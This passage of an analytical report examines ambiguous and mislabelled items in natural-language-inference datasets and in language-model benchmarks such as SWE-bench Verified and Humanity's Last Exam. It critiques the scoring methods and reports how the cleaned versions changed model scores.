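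**Exact match** is the share of items on which the predicted set is the same as the correct set. The correct set for the seminar item is {E, N}, so {E} and {E, N, C} both count as wrong.

**Macro F1** gives partial credit. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, calculates F1 for that label over all items, and averages the three results.

**Group exact match** requires the right set of labels for the original item and the right label for each of its rewrites. On the item about the banned novel, a classifier has to answer both neutral and contradiction for the original wording, only neutral for one rewrite, and only contradiction for the other.

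| Training data | Form of the output | Exact match | Macro F1 | Group exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLI slider ratings | One number | 24.5% | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| AmbiNLI vote shares | Distribution | 21.0% | 63.8% | 10.1% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, relabelled by a model | Distribution | 24.3% | 68.0% | 4.7% |
| MultiNLI and ChaosNLI votes | Yes or no for each label | 15.8% | 63.2% | 0.9% |
| WANLI | Yes or no for each label | 35.1% | 72.5% | 19.1% |
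| WANLI | One of the seven possible sets | 43.6% | 70.7% | 37.8% |

Both WANLI classifiers did well, probably in part because most AmbiEnt items started as imitations of WANLI pairs. The yes-or-no version includes a label if its score passes a cut-off, which Liu and colleagues set to maximise F1 on 100 practice items. The typical cut-off was equivalent to a probability of only about 12 percent, so the classifier added labels readily. This earns partial credit on macro F1, but many of the predicted sets don't exactly match the correct ones. The version that picks one of seven label sets needs no cut-off.

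Liu and colleagues compare the best exact-match score with two figures, 14.3 percent for choosing among the seven sets at random and 89.7 percent for crowdworkers. Neither is a good basis for comparison. The crowdworkers could see the readings and judged only ambiguous items, while the classifiers were also tested on unambiguous ones.

The random baseline is too weak a comparison for the classifiers. About 65 percent of AmbiEnt items have only one label. A classifier that labelled all of those correctly but always gave a single label would therefore score about 65 percent exact match without recognising any ambiguity, compared with 43.6 percent for the best classifier tested.

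An overall score also doesn't show how many of the correct answers were on ambiguous items. A classifier could score about 43.5 percent by getting 60 percent of the single-label items and 13 percent of the ambiguous ones right. Another that got 40 and 50 percent right would have the same overall score, despite being far better at handling ambiguity and far worse at ordinary inference.

The UNLI classifier shows this problem in practice. It rates how likely the hypothesis is from 0 to 1, and each label covers a range of ratings. At the typical cut-offs, neutral covers everything above 0.01, contradiction runs from 0.03 to 0.71, and entailment starts at 0.69. A rating of 0.8 therefore gives {E, N}, and a rating of 0.3 gives {N, C}. The classifier can never output entailment or contradiction alone, so nearly all of its 24.5 percent exact match must come from ambiguous items. It beats the AmbiNLI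 classifier on exact match because it labels almost everything ambiguous, but its group exact match is very low because it cannot give most rewrites a single label.

A trivial strategy can also get a high macro F1. The items have about 1.35 labels each, so each of the three labels is correct for about 45 percent of items on average. A program that predicted all three labels every time would have 100 percent recall and about 45 percent precision, for a macro F1 of around 62 percent. Three of the six classifiers are within two points of that, and the best score, 72.5, is about ten points above it.

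Publishing exact-match scores separately for single-label and ambiguous items would avoid most of these difficulties. Liu and colleagues published their result files, so others may be able to calculate the separate scores for the 2023 classifiers.

### Flagging misleading political claims

Liu and colleagues also tried their WANLI classifier (the yes-or-no version) on 200 political claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. They had InstructGPT paraphrase each claim five times, because a paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence tends either to keep the ambiguity or to settle on one reading. They then used the claim as the premise and each paraphrase as a hypothesis, and counted the claim as ambiguous if the classifier gave more than one label to any of the five pairs.

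One claim was that the market crashed when President Obama was elected. In a paraphrase, the stock market reacted immediately to his election, and the classifier labeled the pair {E, N}. The claim suggests that the election caused the crash without quite stating it, as the fact-checkers had also pointed out.

To score the method, the researchers marked a claim as ambiguous only if PolitiFact's article raised an ambiguity, whether or not they saw one themselves. Recall was 88.8 percent and precision 12.4 percent, so the method raised about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

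Liu and colleagues read the false alarms and report that many involved real ambiguities the fact-checkers had not mentioned. In one, Donald Trump "said, on his very first day in office, he would require" schools to allow guns in classrooms. The first day could be when he said it or when the requirement would start.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The claim ranked Rhode Island "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before becoming eligible for parole, and InstructGPT paraphrased this as murderers there serving among the longest terms. Liu and colleagues think "dead last" could mean either shortest or longest, depending on the speaker's attitude. Most readers would surely take it to mean shortest. If so, the paraphrase was wrong and the classifier reacted to that mistake.

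The high recall also seems to come partly from flagging most of the claims. The recall and precision are consistent with catching 16 of 18 ambiguous claims while flagging 129 of the 200 claims. In that case, flagging claims at random would give a precision of 9 percent, not far below the reported 12.4 percent. The figures are also consistent with catching 24 of 27 while flagging 194, which would be slightly worse than random. The true precision may be much higher, because PolitiFact's articles were not meant to list every ambiguity. To find out, people would have to judge flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which were which.

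## VariErr and LiveNLI: separating mistakes from valid readings

Experts built AmbiEnt's label sets by searching each sentence for possible readings. A simpler method is to keep every label that annotators have already given, but some of those labels are mistakes. Dropping minority labels to remove the mistakes also removes valid readings.

Two ChaosNLI pairs, each with a hundred votes, show the problem. In one, the premise is "Julius nodded gravely" and the hypothesis is that Julius loves to ask questions. Eighty people chose neutral and 20 chose contradiction. It is hard to find a reading that makes the hypothesis false, yet 20 votes are just enough to include contradiction in the label set under Jiang and de Marneffe's rule. In the other, a speaker says that "my unborn children" will never appear on the Today show, and the hypothesis is that no direct descendant of the speaker ever will.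 Entailment got 65 votes and neutral got 34, so a majority rule discards neutral. But grandchildren are descendants too, and the speaker may already have children, so neutral is arguably the better answer.

Vote counts cannot distinguish minority labels that are mistakes from those that reflect valid readings, but the reasons annotators give for their labels might. LiveNLI and VariErr collected a reason with every label, and VariErr later had the annotators judge the reasons.

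### Asking annotators for their reasons

Jiang and de Marneffe identified their ten causes of disagreement by reading the disputed pairs. The four not yet described are implicatures, things a sentence takes for granted, garbled text, and doubt about whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

One of their pairs has the premise "What changed?" and the hypothesis "Nothing changed". The question presupposes that something changed, so the hypothesis contradicts it, but a reader who does not accept that presupposition will answer neutral. Of 100 annotators, 76 chose neutral and 20 chose contradiction.

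The same pair can also have both valid readings and likely mistakes. In another example, the premise says that Jahangir's wife put up a building for her father, the Mughal prime minister, and the hypothesis says that Jahangir was prime minister. The label is contradiction (31 votes) if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, and neutral (45 votes) if the two men could have served at different times. The other 24 people chose entailment, which fits neither reading. Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that they missed a detail.

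These explanations came from the linguists, since nobody had asked the annotators for theirs. For LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues had 48 native English speakers label 122 MultiNLI pairs, with at least ten people per pair. Annotators could choose several labels and had to explain each one, giving 1,415 explanations. Jiang and colleagues call such explanations "ecologically valid" because the same person supplies the label and the reason. In the older e-SNLI dataset, workers explained labels that other people had chosen. An earlier paper on LiveNLI, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with.

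One of the researchers then sorted the pairs again, this time using the annotators' explanations. The result matched the linguists' original sorting poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 (a measure related to kappa, with a similar scale). Experts reading a disputed pair can apparently miss many of the reasons other people disagree about it.

In 28 of the 122 pairs, annotators read the hypothesis as answering different questions. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some annotators considered whether the following was very large, and one pointed out that "most" could mean two pundits out of three. Others accepted that he had a following and considered whether his stance on air strikes explained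 it.

Clear mistakes were rare. Jiang and colleagues found only six responses, on three pairs, in which the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the text. All six labels differed from everyone else's on the same pair. This count includes only mistakes visible in an explanation, so the true number is probably higher. Screening annotators with pairs that had known answers did not help remove such noise.

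LiveNLI also includes 12 pairs on which all five original MultiNLI annotators had agreed. The new annotators disagreed on these too, and gave reasonable explanations for labels that differed from the original. Five matching votes therefore do not prove that a pair has only one valid label.

### The two rounds of VariErr

Weber-Genzel and colleagues wanted annotators to identify their own mistakes. They took 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and gave them to four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. The work had two rounds:

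1. Each annotator chose one or more labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 labels with reasons.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons for a pair, without names and including their own. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know".

A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it in the second round. If several people gave the same label, it stays as long as at least one of them still accepts their reason.

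For example, in the premise of one ambiguous pair, "he" steps across a threshold and Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down.

| Label | Given by annotator | Reason, in short | Accepted by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1 | The picture hit Tommy on the head | 1, 2, 3 |
| Entailment | 2 | The picture hit his head very hard | 1, 2, 3 |
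| Entailment | 3 | Tommy hurt his head with the picture | 1, 2, 3 |
| Neutral | 3 | He may have hurt himself or another man | 1, 2, 3 |
| Contradiction | 4 | Tommy feels a strong emotion but is not hurt | 3 |

Annotator 4 rejected the contradiction label on second look, so it is an error. The annotators who gave the other two labels upheld them, which leaves the label set {E, N}. A majority vote would have chosen entailment.

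The head probably isn't Tommy's, since people rarely hit themselves with pictures and the sentence makes more sense if Tommy is ambushing someone who comes through the door. Only annotator 3 wrote down this reading in the first round, but annotators 1 and 2 accepted it once they had read it. AmbiEnt's crowdworkers likewise accepted readings that they might not have found by themselves. In the second round, annotators can therefore confirm a reading that most of them missed, as long as at least one of them noticed it in the first.

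The procedure is time-consuming. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair.

### How many labels were mistakes?

The annotators produced 878 labels in the first round, if each label is counted once per pair even when several people chose it. They later abandoned 129 of their own labels, or 14.7 percent. The error rate was 20 percent for entailment, 25 percent for contradiction and 6 percent for neutral. Neutral may be easier to defend because the annotator only has to say that the premise leaves something open.

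Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a reason survives if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

| Labels kept | Number of labels | Labels per pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that an author upheld | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

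The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because removing labels that few people support raises agreement whether or not those labels are valid. The number of labels left is more informative. After annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so mistakes account for only part of the variation.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. This is probably the number of pairs in which an annotator rejected at least one of their own reasons, even if someone else upheld the same label. It cannot be the number of pairs with erroneous labels, since only 129 labels were erroneous.

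### Finding the mistakes automatically

If a program could pick out the mistakes, benchmark makers could clean a label set without a second round of annotation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be wrong, then counted how many of each method's top 100 were among the 129 errors.

Two of the methods, Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology, train a small language model on the labels and track the probability it gives each label during training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead read the annotators' reasons and estimated how likely each reason was to make sense. The researchers compared these methods with simple rankings based on human votes.

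| How the labels were ranked | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 14.7% |
| Metadata Archaeology | 18 | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 17.6% |
| Datamaps | 24 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31.3% |
| Fewest of the hundred ChaosNLI votes | 35 | 32.5% |
| Fewest of the four VariErr annotators | 42 | 40.8% |
| Least approval from the other annotators | 47 | 46.5% |

Average precision summarises the whole ranking, and would be 100 percent if every error came before every valid label. GPT-4 put almost as many errors in the top 100 as the other annotators did, but it did worse over the full list. It also had an advantage over the two training-based methods because it saw the reasons and they did not. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

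More than half of the labels that the other annotators liked least were not errors by this definition, because at least one annotator who gave the label stood by it. Nearly all the valid labels that GPT-4 and the human rankings wrongly placed in their top 100 likely errors came from pairs with more than one valid label. These methods could identify disputed pairs but could not separate the mistakes from the valid labels within them.

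The definition of an error also somewhat favors the vote-based rankings. Annotators withdrew 11.4 percent of individual reasons. If they did so independently, two people who gave the same label would both withdraw their reasons only about 1.3 percent of the time. A label that several annotators gave is therefore unlikely to count as an error, and a ranking that puts labels from a single annotator first will score well partly for that reason. The best average precision, 50.4 percent, came from ranking labels by the number of VariErr annotators who gave them and using Datamaps to break ties.

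### Is an author's second look a good test?

Asking the author has a clear advantage over asking other people, because the author can defend an unusual but valid reading that a vote might remove simply for being unusual. The test can still accept a mistake or reject a valid reading.

Annotators sometimes defend their own mistakes. One VariErr premise begins "Boca da Corrida Encumeada (moderate; 5 hours)" and goes on to describe views of a valley. The hypothesis calls this "a moderate text that takes 5 hours to complete". Two annotators chose contradiction because the premise describes a hike. Another chose entailment and suggested that five hours was the reading time. This annotator almost certainly misread a hiking guide, but entailment stays in the label set because they stood by their reason in the second round.

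Entailment may still be defensible here. Half of the hundred ChaosNLI annotators chose it, perhaps because they read "text" as a misprint of "trek". In the second round, annotators judge whether a particular reason makes sense, but a benchmark stores only the label. They can therefore keep a label because of a bad reason, or reject a good label because its author explained it badly.

Annotators may also give up a valid minority reading when they see that nobody else shares it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this pressure by removing the names and having the annotators work in different weeks. But each annotator saw all the reasons for a pair together, so they could tell if nobody else had chosen their label.

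The published counts suggest that seeing other people's answers could matter for the neutral label. Annotators withdrew 61 of their own reasons for neutral, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 35 of those. Annotators may have judged their own reasons too strictly, or those of others too leniently. Asking them to judge their own reasons before showing them the rest would help measure this effect.

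An annotator can be right to withdraw a reason that others accept. In another pair, the premise says that the price of newspaper preprints might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction, since 5 cents is not $5, and later rejected that reason even though two others accepted it. The annotator seems right to have rejected it, because a minimum price of 5 cents doesn't rule out a maximum of $5. Weber-Genzel and colleagues print a sample exchange in which a GPT model gives the withdrawn reason a 90 percent chance of making sense.

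In a model by Chew and colleagues, the odds that an annotator would reject their own reason varied much more between annotators than between pairs, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.05 in log-odds. By their figures, a typical annotator would reject about 7 percent of their own reasons. One who was stricter by one standard deviation would reject 21 percent, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would reject about 2 percent. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

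A gap like this could mean that some annotators made more mistakes in the first round or that they judged more harshly in the second. Another of Chew and colleagues' models, which covers judgments of everyone's reasons, points to harsher judging. Measured by the group's approval, the four annotators wrote reasons of about equal quality (a standard deviation of 0.13), but they differed widely in how readily they approved reasons (1.08). Whether a label counts as an error in VariErr therefore depends heavily on who wrote it.

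Chew and colleagues' numbers do not establish their conclusion that VariErr is better described by a model in which each annotator has a personal correct answer than by one with a single shared answer. A strict judge and a lenient one can differ in what they approve even when they understand a sentence the same way. Approval also varied a lot between pairs (0.97), as it would if some pairs were harder. Chew and colleagues concede that annotators may also agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for overlapping words.

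They also report that annotators rejected their own reasons less often on ambiguous pairs, with odds about a third lower. This may partly result from how ambiguity is defined. The released data appear to mark a pair as ambiguous if more than one label survives the second round, so each label an annotator withdraws makes the pair less likely to count as ambiguous.

### Different reasons for the same label

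Annotators can choose the same label but interpret the text differently. In one LiveNLI pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 16 of the 122 pairs, or 13 percent.

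*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher rate. It sorts explanations into eight types, such as reasoning from word meaning, background knowledge, or what the premise leaves out. Of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with at least three explanations for the same label, 61.2 percent had explanations of more than one type. The rate was 78 percent for entailment and 48 percent for neutral.

The two rates measure different things. LiveNLI counted only very different explanations, while LiTEx can put nearly identical explanations under different types. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" belongs to word meaning, but saying that a man cannot be both tall and short belongs to logical conflict. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.86 when sorting a sample of explanations, so people can apply the types consistently, but two people whose explanations differ in type may still have understood the sentence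 the same way.

Hong and colleagues applied the same types of reason to LiveNLI and VariErr. Two annotators who used the same type of reason usually chose the same label, but two who chose the same label less often used the same type of reason. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that reasons vary more than labels and are more useful for understanding why people disagree. Some types nearly determine the label, however. Annotators who point out missing information almost always choose neutral, so two who both give that type of reason will almost always agree on the label.

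The exceptions are useful for finding mistakes. One pair that appears in both datasets has a premise about an author's hunches and a hypothesis that the hunches were not realistic. Three VariErr annotators chose neutral because the premise does not say whether the hunches were realistic. A LiveNLI annotator chose contradiction but gave a similar reason, that the text did not call the hunches unrealistic. That reason supports neutral under the standard definitions, so the annotator seems to have understood the sentences well enough but used the wrong label.

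Hong and colleagues also found that individual annotators tended to favour certain kinds of reasons. Of the four LiveNLI annotators they compared, one relied on world knowledge in 54 percent of explanations, while two others did so in 16 and 20 percent. An annotator who uses world knowledge to fill gaps in the text will tend to choose entailment or contradiction where a more literal reader chooses neutral.

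### Do particular words cause disagreement?

A benchmark maker might hope to predict disputed pairs from their wording, without collecting annotators' reasons. Words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" are natural words to check, because they change which conclusions a sentence supports. For example, "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. People who lose track of the "no" might make more mistakes.

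However, Choi found that such words explain only about 5 percent of the variation in disagreement in ChaosNLI, measured as entropy, even when they are counted in both the premise and the hypothesis. Hypotheses with such words drew slightly more disagreement, but Choi's program sometimes misclassified hypotheses, and Choi calculates that these errors could account for most of the difference.

The words did not clearly change the kind of disagreement either. Among VariErr pairs with more than one label in the first round, 40 percent of those with such words in the hypothesis contained an error, compared with 33 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations that cited a logical conflict were about equally common in the two groups. Choi's sample was large enough to rule out a big difference but not a small one.

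Chew and colleagues also found that sentence length, shared words and shared names did not reliably predict which VariErr labels would differ from the consensus. Pairs marked as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of such a label, but this result is partly circular because the ambiguity mark comes from the annotations.

### Replacing the caption with the photo

Some disagreement might disappear if annotators could see the situation a sentence describes. This is easy to test with SNLI because its premises are photo captions. Riedler and colleagues built VariNLI-VE from 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo. Each time, they gave a label, a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

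Mean entropy rose from 0.47 bits with the captions to 0.54 with the photos, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One would expect people to agree more with the photos, since a photo can settle what a caption leaves open. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85, and on another 22 the votes moved between labels without changing the entropy. Riedler and colleagues therefore count the pattern of disagreement as changed on 170 pairs, or 75.6 percent. They suggest that photos resolve some ambiguities but also add details that people interpret differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had seen something similar when they gave raters a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.

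The 75.6 percent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one of five people changes their vote, a unanimous pair becomes four-to-one and counts as changed. Nobody judged the same caption twice, so it is unclear how often this would happen without a photo. If each person had a 10 percent chance of answering differently on a second attempt, at least one vote would change on 41 percent of pairs. Riedler and colleagues also chose the pairs so that, according to earlier labels, the photo would make about two-thirds of the hypotheses clearly true or false, so ordinary pairs would probably change less.

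Riedler and colleagues compared each person's two explanations for the 170 changed pairs, making 850 comparisons. In 157 of them, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason, so comparing labels alone would again have missed the change.

People were also fairly sure of their answers when they disagreed. Average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous pairs and about 4.7 on pairs that split three to two, with little difference between captions and photos. If the splits came mostly from guessing, confidence should have been much lower. Confidence is less useful for deciding which side of a split is right, because someone who has misread a caption may feel as sure as someone who has noticed a second reading.

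## Ambiguous questions in current language-model benchmarks

Most tests of current language models use exam questions or programming tasks instead of sentence pairs, but like SNLI, they usually store one correct answer per item. Several teams have revised popular benchmarks to remove or rewrite ambiguous items, often along with items that are wrong. A smaller group of benchmarks keeps ambiguous questions to test how models handle them.

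### Faulty items near the top of the scale

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman wanted to test systems only on items that annotators agreed on, because luck on the disputed ones can decide which system scores higher. Removing faulty items also matters for testing strong models, because when a model gets most answers right, those items can cause most of its remaining errors.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 950 are sound and 50 are faulty because they are ambiguous or because the official answer is wrong. The table uses invented numbers for four models.

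| Model | Errors on 950 sound questions | Errors on 50 faulty questions | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 475 | 40 | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| A | 19 | 40 | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| B | 5 | 40 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| C | 25 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.4% |

Faulty questions cause 68 percent of model A's errors but only 8 percent of the early model's, so cleaning the test would barely change anyone's opinion of the early model. Model B makes about a quarter as many real mistakes as model A, but its reported accuracy is only 1.4 points higher, so the uncleaned test hides most of the progress. People who know about the faulty questions may also blame them for nearly all of model A's errors and overlook its 19 real mistakes.

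Model C has the same reported accuracy as model B but makes five times as many real mistakes, because it gives the official answer to more of the faulty questions. Its interpretations may happen to match those of the people who wrote the test, or its training data may have included the answers.

### "Platinum" versions of older tests

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They wanted "platinum" versions on which a perfect score is possible, so that every remaining error comes from the model. The benchmarks cover areas such as school mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and questions about pictures.

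They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. If only the official answer was wrong, they corrected it. They removed a question if it contradicted itself, had some other clear flaw such as missing information, or was ambiguous enough to have several plausible answers. One question begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions "the twenty stalls". Another asks whether a baby in a photo has socks on, when there is no way to tell.

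Apart from the picture questions, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, or 10 percent, and corrected the answers to 26. They removed 352 of the 600 picture questions. The table covers three of the tests. SVAMP and GSM8K contain school mathematics problems, and Winograd contains questions about what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Corrected | Average errors per model, before | After |
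|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

The inspection showed that faulty questions caused about three-quarters of the errors on SVAMP and about half on GSM8K, but only a tenth on Winograd, where most errors were real mistakes by the models.

Faulty questions do not always lower a score. GSM8K had 27 of them, but cleaning the benchmark reduced the average model's errors by only about five, so the model must have given the official answer to most of them. Some of these questions may have had an obvious intended reading. Models may also have memorised some answers, since GSM8K has been public for years.

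Winograd questions look ambiguous, but common sense gives the answer. In one, the speaker stirred coffee with a pen, which turned out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, gave the wrong answer when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues kept the question because a careful reader can see that ink in the coffee is the problem.

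The cleaned tests also revealed that three models tended to name the first of two events when asked which happened second. When the researchers generated more questions of this kind, each of the three models failed on over 85 percent of them.

The method can miss an ambiguous question if every model happens to choose the official reading. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call their counts of faulty questions a lower bound.

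For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators classified errors in part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and traced questions to their original source where possible. They suggested correct answers but left MMLU's original answers in place, so users of the resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, can decide how to treat each type of error. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with MMLU-Redux on 100 mathematics questions that both projects had checked, and found one disagreement.

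Recent models make fewer simple mistakes, but tests of reliability have also become stricter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four related prompts. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Faulty prompts distort scores more under this kind of scoring. If 1 percent of prompts were faulty and spread at random, about 4 percent of the groups would contain at least one.

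### Unclear programming tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a model the description of a problem reported in an open-source Python project, and the model has to change the code to fix it. The model succeeds if its change passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. When the description is vague, several fixes can be reasonable even though only one passes the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 tasks by 93 software developers, with three developers per task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer excluded the task. The developers flagged 38.3 percent of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1 percent for their tests. The review excluded 68.3 percent of tasks for these or other problems.

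In one task, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting but did not say whether the developers should make the setting work or abandon it. The hidden test required the function to warn, in exact words, that the setting was being phased out. The project's developers had chosen those words in a discussion the model could not see.

GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the tasks in the original SWE-bench but 33.2 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The cleaned set has a larger share of short tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with the review having removed impossible tasks.

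OpenAI acknowledged that excluding a task because one person objects will also remove some sound tasks. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8 percent of the excluded tasks to reach 16 percent overall. At least some excluded tasks were therefore possible, though a model might also pass by guessing the reading that the tests required.

Many flawed tasks survived the review. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, an estimate based partly on three people having already checked each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that found more. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of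 them, or about 82 tasks. At least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is therefore flawed, and the share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

The best score by then was 80.9 percent, so the flawed tasks could explain most of the remaining 19 percent, but only if the best model failed nearly all of them. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added that setting.

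GPT-5.2 thus had the same advantage as model C in the invented example. A model may solve an underspecified task only because it has seen the original solution, so these tasks can inflate scores as well as lower them. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 percent are broken.

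The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. But in the agent review, weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1 percent of tasks, too few to explain the whole 7.7-point gap between the pass rate and the share of sound tasks. The model had probably also guessed or memorized some unstated requirements.

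### Humanity's Last Exam and its revisions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the questions as "precise and unambiguous". Experts with graduate degrees reviewed them, and the makers later paid outsiders to report errors.

The makers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. This rule keeps the test hard but also favours faulty questions, since a model will usually fail a question whose official answer is wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage. If 5 percent of 70,000 submissions had been faulty and the models had failed all of them, faulty questions would have made up about 27 percent of those sent to reviewers.

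A separate team, mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the explanation. The team also compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts made the final decision. A question counted as valid only if it was clear and complete enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution, given the usual assumptions in its field.

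Reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Of the revisions, 519 changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, and the other 624 changed the question or the official answer.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
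| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The ranking of these models did not change, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points on the original test and 4.9 on the revised one. On the text-only questions where the team had changed the question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent.

Little of this rise seems to come from resolving ambiguity. In about 90 percent of the faults Zhai and colleagues found in official answers, the answer was simply wrong. Faults in the wording of questions were less common, and most involved notation or missing information. The revision may also have shifted some answers towards those that models tend to produce, because the reviewers used model output as evidence, although experts made the final decisions.

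When the team repaired faulty questions, models' average stated confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. Low confidence might therefore help benchmark makers find unclear questions, but a repair that adds missing information can also make a question easier, which could explain some of the rise.

If the 624 revisions are right, a perfect model could unfairly lose marks on up to a quarter of the original questions. HLE's makers have also continued to correct the test. According to Scale Labs, HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version, is meant for researchers to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. A language model checks whether each answer matches the official one, so HLE-Diamond also depends on each question having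 a single agreed answer.

### Tests that keep the ambiguity

AmbigQA, released in 2020, was an early question-answering dataset of questions with more than one plausible answer. Saparina and Lapata applied a similar idea to databases in AMBROSIA (2024), where the model has to write the queries that answer an English question.

The question "What activities does each gym offer?" can be a request for a separate list of each gym's classes or for only the classes that all the gyms have in common. Saparina and Lapata count a question as ambiguous if it supports at least two queries that return different results from the given database. Liu and colleagues had used a similar rule in AmbiEnt, where a second reading matters only if it changes the label. The database must therefore allow both readings, so the gym database includes yoga, which several gyms offer, alongside other classes.

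AMBROSIA covers 846 databases and three kinds of ambiguity. The first is scope, as with "each" in the gym question. The second is attachment, as in "Show the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", where the contract type may apply to both groups or only to the editors. The third is vagueness, as in "Who issued CD Special?", where the answer could be a bank, one of its branches, or both. Liu and colleagues left most vague items out of AmbiEnt, but a database user needs to know which answer they are getting.

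People wrote the questions and a clear version of each reading. A language model generated the databases, and the researchers discarded more than half of its initial suggestions for the databases' contents.

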